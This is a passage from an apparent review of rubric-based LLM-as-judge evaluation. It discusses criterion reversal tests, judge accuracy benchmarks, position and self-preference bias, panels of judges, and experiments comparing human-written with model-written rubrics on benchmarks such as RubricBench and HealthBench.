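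### Reversing the answer, then the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues accept that difficulty could produce the association, so they also ran tests that hold difficulty constant. They chose one criterion for each of 500 HealthBench conversations and had another small model, Mistral-7B, write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. They checked the pairs by hand, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both answers. Of the 500 pairs, 493 were usable.

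| Answer written to meet the criterion | Answer written to violate it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judged met | Judged not met (the right result) | 186 (37.7%) |
| Judged not met | Judged met | 88 (17.8%) |
| Judged met | Judged met | 107 (21.7%) |
| Judged not met | Judged not met | 112 (22.7%) |

The judge marked the criterion as met for 59% of the answers written to meet it and 40% of those written to violate it. Differences in difficulty between criteria can't explain this gap, because the two answers in each pair were judged on the same criterion. About 60% of the individual verdicts were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

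Mistral-7B may have caused some of the failures. A judge that ignored the answers would give both answers in a pair the same verdict, but in 88 pairs the verdicts were reversed. Random error could produce this, and so could negative criteria, if either model treated "met" as meaning "good". For example, when asked to "meet" a criterion about failing to mention a risk, Mistral-7B may well have mentioned the risk. The manual check should have caught the worst cases, and separate results for positive and negative criteria would show how many remained.

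In the other test, the answers stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criteria. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of 1,000 cases with answers by Gemma and 32.2% with answers by LLaMA. I think this is weaker evidence than the first result, even though it looks worse, because in nearly all the other cases (82.4% of the total for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA) the judge gave "not met" both times, which can be correct. An answer that never mentions ibuprofen meets neither "recommends ibuprofen" nor "advises against ibuprofen". Only a strict denial, such as "does not recommend ibuprofen", has to reverse the verdict. The judge gave "met" for both versions, which is much harder to defend, in 0.8% of cases for Gemma and 3.1% for LLaMA.

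Both tests used one small judge that few developers would now choose. The overclaiming test is better evidence that the problem extends beyond small models, because seven judges missed most of the edits that mattered.

### Accuracy on single criteria

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often different judges get a single verdict right. They collected real model answers, along with criteria that people had written or checked, all about following instructions. Four strong models marked whole checklists, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. The 2,034 cases on which they now agreed became the "easy" set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments in the remaining cases, and the 1,452 on which those two agreed became the "hard" set.

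| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy | Balanced accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B, the judge in the reversal tests, reached only 65% on the easy set, so its weakness as a judge probably explains part of the reversal results. But large, well-regarded models can also do badly on the hard set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, barely above chance, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. The highest score was 84.8%, from o3, which had helped set the labels.

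These figures don't estimate how often a judge errs in everyday use, because the benchmark excludes criteria on which models agreed immediately. The labels are also imperfect. Two people checked 160 of them and agreed with 85%, so even a perfect judge would score well below 100%, but this noise is far too small to explain a score of 56%. RubricBench, covered in the next section, also found judges misapplying correct human criteria.

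Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it judged one criterion at a time (82.2%) than when it judged the whole checklist in one call (70.4%). Their selection of cases favours this result. The four models had disagreed on every criterion in the benchmark when they read the whole checklist, and the "easy" labels are the verdicts the models reached when judging one criterion at a time. The RAND report found no consistent advantage for itemised grading, and Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges both ways and found that their main conclusions held in each case. Separate calls may still help, but probably by less than 12 points.

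Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points in the same experiment. Combining separate calls with reasoning also brought judges' scores closer together. Three judges' scores for one model's set of answers ranged from 55% to 80% when each judge marked the whole checklist without reasoning. With both changes, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, so the choice of judge could still change a model's score by 12 points.

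Judges had particular trouble judging whether an answer kept to an assigned persona, which is partly a matter of opinion, and whether it had the required format. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about the order of items. A short program can often check format and order exactly, so there's little reason to use a language model for those criteria.

### Order and wording

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that position bias affects rubric scoring as well as comparisons between two answers. Choosing from a rubric's list of possible scores is like answering a multiple-choice question, and some models favour options in certain positions. When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also shifts the scores, which is a reason to grade each criterion in a separate call. Averaging over a few random orders of the options reduced the error for most models, but agreement with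 people improved mainly for models that had a strong bias to begin with.

Deng and colleagues found that paraphrasing students' answers made almost no difference, while typing errors and added filler words lowered accuracy. Automatically substituting synonyms lowered it the most, but some substitutions also changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a lower grade was not always wrong. This problem is common in rewording tests, so someone has to check that edits meant to be harmless are. Natural-looking edits to the rubric can also shift a judge's verdicts while its scores on standard benchmarks hold steady.

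### Judges grading their own answers

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or related models' answers too high, is hard to measure because those answers may really be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check. They looked only at criteria an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both, and a judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

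On simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most were only slightly above it, and the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming problems, where the judge had to read code and decide whether it would pass each test, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio can be very high even when mistakes are rare. For example, a judge that passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20.

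GPT-5's programs might fail in subtler ways that any judge would miss. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, and in the easiest band it made no such errors on its own programs. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest band, with a wide margin of error, so difficulty may explain more of its result.

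A model may also approve its own faulty code without favouring it, because it misreads the programming problem when judging, as it did when writing the code. Removing signs of authorship would help against favouritism but not against this repeated misreading. Among nine open-weight judges, the ratio on programming problems was 1.88 for answers the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its other answers, which is some evidence of favouritism. But answers that are easy to recognise may differ in other ways, so this doesn't settle the cause.

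On HealthBench, where no program supplies the correct verdicts, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five large models. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overscored its own answers by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the smallest Gemma model overscored its own by almost 11. A few points can change the order of leading models. But only half of the 12 judges clearly favored their own answers (a ratio above 1), and Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.71, was harder on its own answers than on others'. These figures measure disagreement with the models' majority vote, and physicians might have agreed with the judge in some cases.

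Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria and on topics such as communication and emergency referral than on accuracy. More reasoning didn't remove it. On the simple instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to about 1.6 with reasoning turned on, even though its accuracy also rose, from 84% to 92%.

A model can also gain an advantage when it writes the criteria. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) report in *ProfBench* that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores above 97% of the maximum on DeepResearch-Bench, for which the same model wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. For their own benchmark, 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote the tasks and criteria without help from language models, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 65.9%.

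The contrast is suggestive, but it does not come from an experiment. The two benchmarks use different questions, and Wang and colleagues consider many of those in DeepResearch-Bench easy. The reference answers alone could also have raised Gemini's score, since a model's answers are likely to resemble a reference that it wrote. To isolate the effect of the criteria, the same judge would have to grade the same answers with two different rubrics.

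*ProfBench* offers a practical check on the judge. For each model, Wang and colleagues subtract the experts' average score from the judge's, then take the difference between the largest and smallest of these errors. If a judge overrates three models by 5, 2 and 1 points, the result is 4. If it overrates all three by 5, the result is 0, because uniform leniency doesn't affect the ranking. The check needs expert verdicts on answers from every model in the comparison.

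### Other model families and panels of judges

One remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Using another model from the same company isn't enough, since GPT-5's ratio was 11.9 for programs by gpt-oss-120b, the other OpenAI model in the study. An outside judge works well when all the answers come from one company's models, but in a comparison of all the leading models, almost any strong judge will be from the same family as one of the models being graded.

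Panels are meant to solve this by outvoting the judge related to the model being graded. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. On the programming problems, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.2 with the panel, which is still a large bias. On the simple instructions, none of the reductions was statistically clear.

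Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, a variety of model families. The regression they cite doesn't support this, because it measures the average self-preference of a panel's members before they vote, and that average is higher in panels with more accurate members. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence that voting helps, but it doesn't show which members to choose.

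As with the Rwandan juries, a panel can't correct an error that all its members share. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of verdicts but their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 10.4%. Pombal and colleagues looked for shared errors on criteria that every model's answer had failed, where the only correct verdict is "not met". If the judges' errors were independent, their verdicts on these criteria would agree no more than chance predicts, giving a Krippendorff's alpha of 0. The five judges' alpha was 0.31 on the simple instructions, with only 60 items, and 0.15 on 1,850 items from the programming problems. So the judges share some errors, though far from all.

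Rao and Callison-Burch looked for errors shared by judges of different designs. They compared two decision models, Jev from the company TypeSafe and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on nine sets of human-graded work. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation, so one might expect it to make different mistakes from a language model. Jev often did about as well as the language models, which cost 29 to 325 times as much when they judged one criterion at a time.

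The three language models shared most of Jev's most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded levels, 84 in all, and checked the language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer on comparable items. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

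Not all of these confident errors count as mistakes by the judges. Of the 72 on work graded by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The raters also had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read versions of the rubrics prepared by Rao and Callison-Burch. On essays by learners of English, people placed 36% of the ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each placed at most about 4% there. The raters may have followed a convention that the judges' rubric left out. If so, adding it to the rubric would help more than adding another judge. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing this with sample essays for each level but have not yet done so.

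No jury that combined the judges was reliably more accurate than the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a cascade, which uses the decision model's verdict when its confidence is high and a language model's verdict otherwise. The largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points when the second stage was an inexpensive language model, even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight. Cascades saved money, often more than half the cost of the best language model.

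Repeated runs of one judge share even more errors. Deng and colleagues had their grader mark each student answer right or wrong ten times. The runs were almost unanimous on 86% of the answers, but 19% of the grades on those answers were still wrong.

Criteria on which judges disagree, like those on which experts disagree, may need rewriting. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on the simple instructions fell when they dropped the criteria on which judges disagreed most. Dropping such criteria from a medical rubric, however, could remove many of those about communication and emergency referral, which matter to patients even though judges grade them badly. Having clinicians grade those criteria would keep them in the score.

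## Experiments that replace human criteria with model-written ones

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven model judges the same 1,147 pairs of answers and changed only the rubric. The judges picked the better answer 22 to 28 percentage points more often with criteria written by people than with their own. The pairs are unusually hard, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday use. But a second research group got a similar result on the same pairs, and the gap also appears when people do the grading.

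### One judge, three rubrics

Zhang and colleagues took their pairs of answers from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, in which the better answer is already labelled. They kept a pair if it was difficult in at least one of three ways: the request combined several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone; or judge models made two or more errors of reasoning when they compared the answers.

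Nine annotators wrote the criteria from the request, without seeing either answer. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria, including some for needs the user didn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Two annotators worked separately on each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria they agreed on.

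Each judge then compared the answers without a rubric, using a rubric it had written from the request, and using the human rubric. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
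| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Criteria the judges wrote themselves helped most of them a little. Six judges gained 1.6 to 6.5 points compared with using no rubric, and DeepSeek-v3.2, which started lowest, gained 19. The stronger model did not write much better criteria. When each used its own rubrics, Gemini-3-Pro scored only 2.4 points higher than Gemini-3-Flash, the lighter model in the same series.

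More computation didn't close the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. When the models refined their rubrics, GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0% to 58.2%. But with only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. OpenRubric, the generation method that gave the best results, produced about 15 criteria per request, so the generated rubrics were not too short.

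### Criteria that reverse the verdict

One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a result. The human-written rubric requires an answer to point out that the rate and compounding frequency are missing, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask the user for the missing information. The model-written rubric checks whether the arithmetic is correct under the assumed rate. Under that rubric, the answer that assumed 3% passes, and the answer that asked for the rate fails because it contains no number.

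Correct arithmetic is of little use here because the answer depends on the assumed growth rate and on what the user meant. At 3% a year, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years, and at 5% to about 519,000. If the user meant to save 120,000 every year, the total at 3% would be about 5.7 million, nearly 20 times the first figure. Under the model's rubric, any of these results would pass as long as the arithmetic was correct.

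Another user asked for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and to say which cases it covers. The model's rubric required full coverage and a particular software library that the user had never mentioned. It therefore favoured a partial converter that claimed to be complete over an honest answer with a limited scope. In both examples, the model broke the request into a list of deliverables without checking whether the request made sense as written.

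The same tendency reduced accuracy most on the benchmark's roughly 80 safety pairs. Gemini-3-Flash judged 25.3% of them correctly with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. One request asked for a lurid description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric gave credit for a refusal, but the model's rubric gave credit for dialogue and sensory detail, so under the model's rubric the refusal failed and the lurid answer passed.

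Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often lack the safety awareness to propose the right criteria. Their prompt may also have contributed to the poor result, because it asks for a checklist to judge whether an answer strictly follows every directive in the request. For a harmful request, such a checklist is bound to favour compliance. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, repeated the test with a prompt that asks the model to consider what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail. Gemini-3-Flash's own rubrics then gave 50.0% on the safety pairs, about twice the earlier figure but still no better than guessing. Human rubrics gave 92.5% in the same study, though with a different judge.

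### People grading with a model's criteria

A weak judge might be unable to properly apply criteria it wrote, even if they were good. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had two experienced annotators compare the answers in 100 random pairs, using human-written rubrics and rubrics written by a Gemini model. Gemini graded the same pairs with both sets of rubrics, so the experiment covered all four combinations of human or model author and human or model grader.

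| | Human criteria | Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **People grade** | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| **Gemini grades** | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Switching from human criteria to Gemini's caused a drop of 31 points when people graded and 29 when Gemini did. Switching from human graders to Gemini caused a drop of 9 points with human criteria and 7 with Gemini's. On these pairs, replacing the criteria caused a drop three to four times as large as replacing the graders did. With only 100 pairs, chance could account for much of the difference between the graders, but not for a drop of about 30 points.

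The annotators had to follow a list that often left out the deciding point, so the 61% doesn't measure how well they could pick the better answer on their own. They might have done much better by ignoring the list. The study didn't test people choosing without a rubric, so it can't show how much the human criteria helped them or how much Gemini's criteria held them back. For a company that asks staff to grade against a generated checklist, the comparison with no rubric is the important one.

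### Mistakes with correct criteria

With human criteria, the best judge was still wrong on about 15% of the pairs. Some of these errors came from how judges applied the rubric. In one case, a user needed code to keep randomly placed planets apart, and the rubric required a complete function the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer supplied only a fragment, but chose it anyway because it explained the fault better. In a version of the SQL case, a judge chose a program because it compiled, although the part meant to do the conversion contained only comments.

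*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes the same problem in marking students' mathematics. Experts withheld marks when a solution lacked a step the rubric required, while model judges were lenient if the approach looked plausible or the final answer was correct. In two of the paper's cases, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a mark. Checking the judge's explanations would not catch this, because the explanations were correct.

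Zhang and colleagues had their judges mark each criterion, then write a justification and pick a winner, so a judge could record that an answer had failed an essential requirement and still choose it. A program that adds up separate verdicts, as HealthBench's does, removes some of this freedom. If a program had made the final choice and given the essential requirement enough weight, the planet fragment would have lost.

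Other cases that Zhang and colleagues classify as judging errors look more like gaps in the rubric. Two answers to an ambiguous question about hydration met every criterion, so the judge had to choose on another basis and picked the one it rated healthier. Another request was for a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player, and the other wasn't a screenplay but presented a real player in a college setting. Both failed the NFL requirement, and the judge chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria. It's hard to see what else the judge should have done, since the rubric had no weights and no rule for this situation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explicit weights, or a distinction between hard and soft requirements, could help.

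Sun and colleagues examined 42 pairs that GPT-OSS-120B misjudged with both human rubrics and rubrics produced by their own method. They attribute 19 of the errors to checks the judge couldn't perform reliably, such as whether an answer starts with a verb or whether a chemistry calculation contains an error. Another 18 pairs depended on taste, which no criterion could settle, and the remaining five probably had the wrong label. Better criteria would not help much with any of these.

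### How much the choice of pairs matters

With no rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 40%, which is worse than guessing. This can happen because the benchmark is weighted towards pairs in which the worse answer is longer, tidier or more confident. A judge that prefers long answers will be wrong more often than not on such pairs, but would score very well on pairs in which the longer answer is better. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a judge is right in ordinary use.

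The measured benefit of self-written rubrics may also be unstable, because it depends on the model's accuracy without a rubric. When Sun and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on the same pairs with no rubric and a nearly identical prompt, it scored 56.1%, 16 points higher than in the original study. They don't explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics raised its accuracy by 6.5 points in the original study but lowered it by 4.3 points in the rerun.

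The gap between self-written and human rubrics replicated much better. In the rerun, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the human ones, a gap of 24.1 points, compared with 28.3 in the original. The rerun used the same pairs and human rubrics, so it confirms the measurement but can't show whether other pairs would give a similar gap.

The gap has to be smaller on easier pairs. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, three general benchmarks for comparing answers. It averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with its own. Perfect criteria could raise the first score by only 13 points and the second by 21.5, so a gap of 24 to 28 points is impossible on these benchmarks. The actual gap is unknown because none of the three was tested with human rubrics.

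The drop from 87.0% to 78.5% shows that a generated rubric can be worse than none. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the judge's score fell from 96.1% to 80.7%. On precise instructions, where a checklist suits the task, it rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70.2%. The likely reason for the overall drop is that the prompts made the judge ignore everything outside its rubric, which it had written before seeing the answers. Without a rubric, it could consider anything in the answers.

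### What "hallucinated" criteria are

Zhang and colleagues also compared the human criteria with lists generated by five methods. The generated lists contained 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list, a share the researchers call the hallucination rate.

A "hallucination" here is any criterion that the annotators did not include. The name is misleading because, in writing about language models, the word usually means a false statement. The matching was also strict, since the model that did it had to reject any generated criterion that was noticeably broader than the human one. People who checked 200 of the generated criteria agreed with the model's matching 79% of the time.

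The length of a list also affects its hallucination rate. Suppose the human rubric has five criteria and a model writes 15 distinct ones, including those five. The other ten count as hallucinated even if they are all sensible, so the rate is 67%. OpenRubric wrote about 15 criteria per list and had a rate of 73%, while RocketEval wrote about four and had the lowest rate, 54%.

A different measure suggests that most of the extra criteria have some use. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary individual criteria were, given the request. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented rules. A model's rating is weak evidence of what users need, but the difference is far smaller than a hallucination rate of 70% would suggest. Leaving out the deciding criterion is probably the more serious fault. The savings rubric would have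 given the right verdict if it had also included a heavily weighted criterion about the missing rate.

### Whether human rubrics have a built-in advantage

Zhang and colleagues count a verdict as correct when it matches the label for the pair, and much of the source data records people's preferences. If the people who wrote the human rubrics share habits of judgment with the people who stated those preferences, the human rubrics will predict the labels well even where those habits are debatable, and a model that writes different but defensible criteria will score lower.

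The savings example shows how this could happen. All three human criteria concern whether to ask for the rate or guess it, so an answer that asks meets all three and one that guesses meets none. The annotators had in effect decided in advance which answer was better, and the benchmark measures whether the label agrees with them. Another answer might show the result at several rates, clearly marked as examples, and then ask for the user's rate. Many users would probably like that answer best, but a strict judge would fail it on the criterion against calculating from guesses.

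The procedure may have added to the human-written rubrics' advantage. Keeping only the criteria on which two annotators agreed moves a rubric towards common opinion, which preference labels also tend to reflect. The team also tested some rubrics on other answers to check that they separated good answers from poor ones, while the model judges wrote theirs without that kind of feedback. The experiment therefore compares a single model with a small team that had a reviewer and some test material, and one person writing alone might well have done worse than the team.

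There is some evidence that the result is not purely circular. The labels came with the source datasets, and the annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, so they could not have written them to justify a label. Human rubrics also sometimes misled the judge, and in the rerun GPT-OSS-120B chose the wrong answer on 194 of the 1,147 pairs when it used them. One request was for a polite email saying that the user had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric gave credit for completeness, so the judge chose a long reply full of unrequested topics over the short one labelled as better. In a fiction example, the verdict depended on whether the story mentioned a particular breakfast item.

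Sun and colleagues scored 82.8% with criteria they had derived from other pairs with preference labels, almost the same as with human rubrics. The two sets of criteria still led to different verdicts on about a quarter of the pairs. So a rubric doesn't need a human author to do well on this benchmark. The judges' own rubrics seem to lack information about which differences between answers matter to the people who label them.

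A cleaner test would use labels that don't depend on anyone's preference and compare a model's rubric with rubrics that two people wrote separately. The agreement between the two human rubrics would show how much of the gap between human and model rubrics comes from differences that any two authors would have.

### JudgeBench and newer judges

JudgeBench comes closer to the first of these requirements. Its questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and only one answer in each pair is correct, so shared taste can't explain the results. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used JudgeBench's 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, along with PPE, a large set of preferences from users of the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena. Each judge wrote its own rubrics, either from the request alone or after reading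 eight sample answers.

| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Rubric from the request alone | Rubric written after sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four comparisons. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. But a rubric unrelated to correctness should give about 50% accuracy, so noise can't fully explain the two JudgeBench results, which are well below 50%. The criteria may have favoured wrong answers, for instance by rewarding full, tidy explanations.

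Ties may also have lowered the judge's accuracy. In this study, the judge marks each answer separately and prefers one only if its total is strictly higher. Two answers by the same model will often meet the same yes/no criteria and so tie. If a fifth of the pairs tied and every tie counted as an error, a judge that was right on 53.6% of the other pairs would be right on 42.9% overall. Its criteria would then be nearly useless, but not harmful. Reporting ties separately would show whether this was the case.

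Sample answers restored most of the lost accuracy, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench was more accurate than with no rubric. Half the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, and may have given GPT-4o information about the correct solution. A more elaborate method from Shen and colleagues, which used the same samples, lost 12.6 points when they all came from GPT-4o instead, which fits this explanation.

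Judges newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, don't show such a large loss, at least on RubricBench. In tests there by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with its own. Five other judges averaged 57.4% with no rubric and 57.3% with their own, but individual results ranged from a loss of 6.1 points for a large Qwen3.5 model to a gain of 7.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These judges always had to choose one of the two answers, so ties could not have lowered their scores. The tests did not repeat the JudgeBench experiment, and a model released after GPT-4o can still lose accuracy by writing its own criteria, as the fall from 87.0% to 78.5% on the general benchmarks shows. The newer results support only the narrower conclusion that, on hard pairs, a rubric the judge writes from the request alone doesn't dependably improve accuracy.

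Who writes the rubric also matters when answers are scored individually rather than compared in pairs. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares, question by question, the scores that answers receive under model-written and human rubrics. The rank correlation was between 0.33 and 0.55, depending on how the model wrote the criteria. A correlation of 1 would mean that both kinds of rubric put the answers in the same order. Yet for some methods, the average score over all questions was within 5% of the average under human rubrics. As with the Rwandan ratings, similar averages can hide disagreement about individual answers, though scores under two people's rubrics would not correlate perfectly either.

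Models write better rubrics when they are given more than the question. In *ARB* (2023), an early test on advanced problems, GPT-4 wrote rubrics from a reference solution and a few examples of human rubrics. Human raters scored the rubrics' coverage of the essential steps at 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5 on average, but GPT-4 was poor at assigning points to the steps by importance.

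## Trials of better ways to generate criteria

A model that writes criteria from the question alone has to predict which differences between answers will matter. Researchers have tried also giving it pairs of good and bad answers, rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions, people's preferences between answers, and guidance or a bank of criteria from experts. On some tests, the resulting rubrics do almost as well as human-written ones. In every trial, though, people had supplied labels, examples or rules before the automation began.

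The trials also measure different things. Some test whether a generated rubric is worded like an expert's, others whether it gives answers the same scores as the expert's rubric, and others whether it gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Contrasting good and bad answers

Sun and colleagues reached 82.8% on RubricBench with Support Vector Rubrics, which selects criteria from a bank of about 1,000 instead of writing a new rubric for each question. A model built the bank beforehand from HelpSteer3, a public collection of answer pairs in which people marked the better answer. For each pair, the model was given both answers and people's preference, and it proposed two to six criteria that the preferred answer met more fully. A program then merged near-duplicates.

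Next, a small neural network learned to tell from the words of a question which criteria are relevant to it, and training also set a general weight for each criterion. To compare answers A and B, a judge gives each selected criterion a value z, positive if A does better on it and negative if B does. The method then calculates

margin = sum of (relevance × weight × z)

and picks A if the margin is above zero. Suppose A wins on "returns the rewritten text", for which relevance × weight is 0.6, and B wins on "uses clear headings", for which it is 0.1. The largest possible z is 1.25, so the margin is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 and A wins. With equal weights, the two answers would tie.

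Training concentrated on pairs where the margin was wrong or only just right. For these questions, a model wrote extra answers that looked plausible but were worse than the preferred one, then proposed criteria to tell them apart. The bank was final after three rounds. For a new question, the method selects six criteria before anyone has seen an answer.

Accuracy depended on both contrasting the two answers and weighting the criteria. When Sun and colleagues asked the model what makes a good answer, instead of what separates the two answers, accuracy fell to 73.5%. With equal weights on the six selected criteria, accuracy fell to 64.3%, but with only the top criterion it was 81.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the one criterion that decides a pair and not letting the others outweigh it. The bank also worked with four judges that had no part in building it, with accuracy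 between 77.4% and 82.4%.

There are reasons to doubt that the method has matched human authors more generally. RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the test questions, but the bank could still reflect the preferences of the people who labelled both sets. On the three general benchmarks, where the judge did worse with its own rubrics than with none, the method averaged 87.2%. This was only 0.2 points better than using no rubric, so these results give little reason to use one.

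The selected criteria also have little to do with some of the questions. Only 34 of the 45,693 selections on RubricBench were criteria about code or science, although the method judged more than 82% of the pairs in those subjects correctly. Criteria about safety, such as the clarity of a refusal, made up nearly a third of the selections on a benchmark where about 7% of the pairs concern safety. The bank can evidently predict which answer people prefer using criteria that don't describe what makes it better, so its content validity is much weaker than its accuracy suggests.

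The bank's mistakes fit this account. When one user pasted in 29 unlabelled numbers, the bank ranked a confident calculation above a question about what they were, the same error as in the savings example. When another user wanted a personal statement polished, it ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the revised text. On RubricBench's safety pairs, the bank scored 83.8%, nearly nine points below human rubrics.

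### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

In *RubricRAG*, a program finds the 20 HealthBench questions closest in meaning to a new question and puts their physician-written rubrics into the prompt. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, then uses them as a starting point for the new rubric.

The trial compared this method with writing rubrics from the question alone, writing them with 20 randomly chosen examples, and training the model on physicians' rubrics in two ways. Fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the physicians' rubrics, while reinforcement learning rewarded it mainly for writing rubrics that resembled them. The table gives the results on 300 questions. The last column shows how closely the scores of physicians' answers under the generated rubrics tracked their scores under the physicians' rubrics.

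| Source of the rubric | Shared words (0–1) | Similar meaning (0–1) | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Random examples | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| Similar examples, with reasoning | 0.304 | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| Similar examples, without reasoning | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

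A generated rubric's resemblance to an expert's is clearly a poor guide to whether it will score like one. Both trained models shared more words with the physicians' rubrics than the untrained model did when writing from the question alone. But fine-tuning made the criteria less similar in meaning, and reinforcement learning produced the lowest correlation of all.

Examples may help simply by showing the model not to deduct points for good behaviour. Physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the rubrics written from the question alone, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. A sample rubric from the paper, for a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, suggests why. Five of its ten criteria deduct points for doing the right thing. One of them gives −4 points to an answer that "Does not downplay the urgency of complications in a resource-limited setting".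 A perfect answer would meet all ten criteria and score 17 − 17 = 0.

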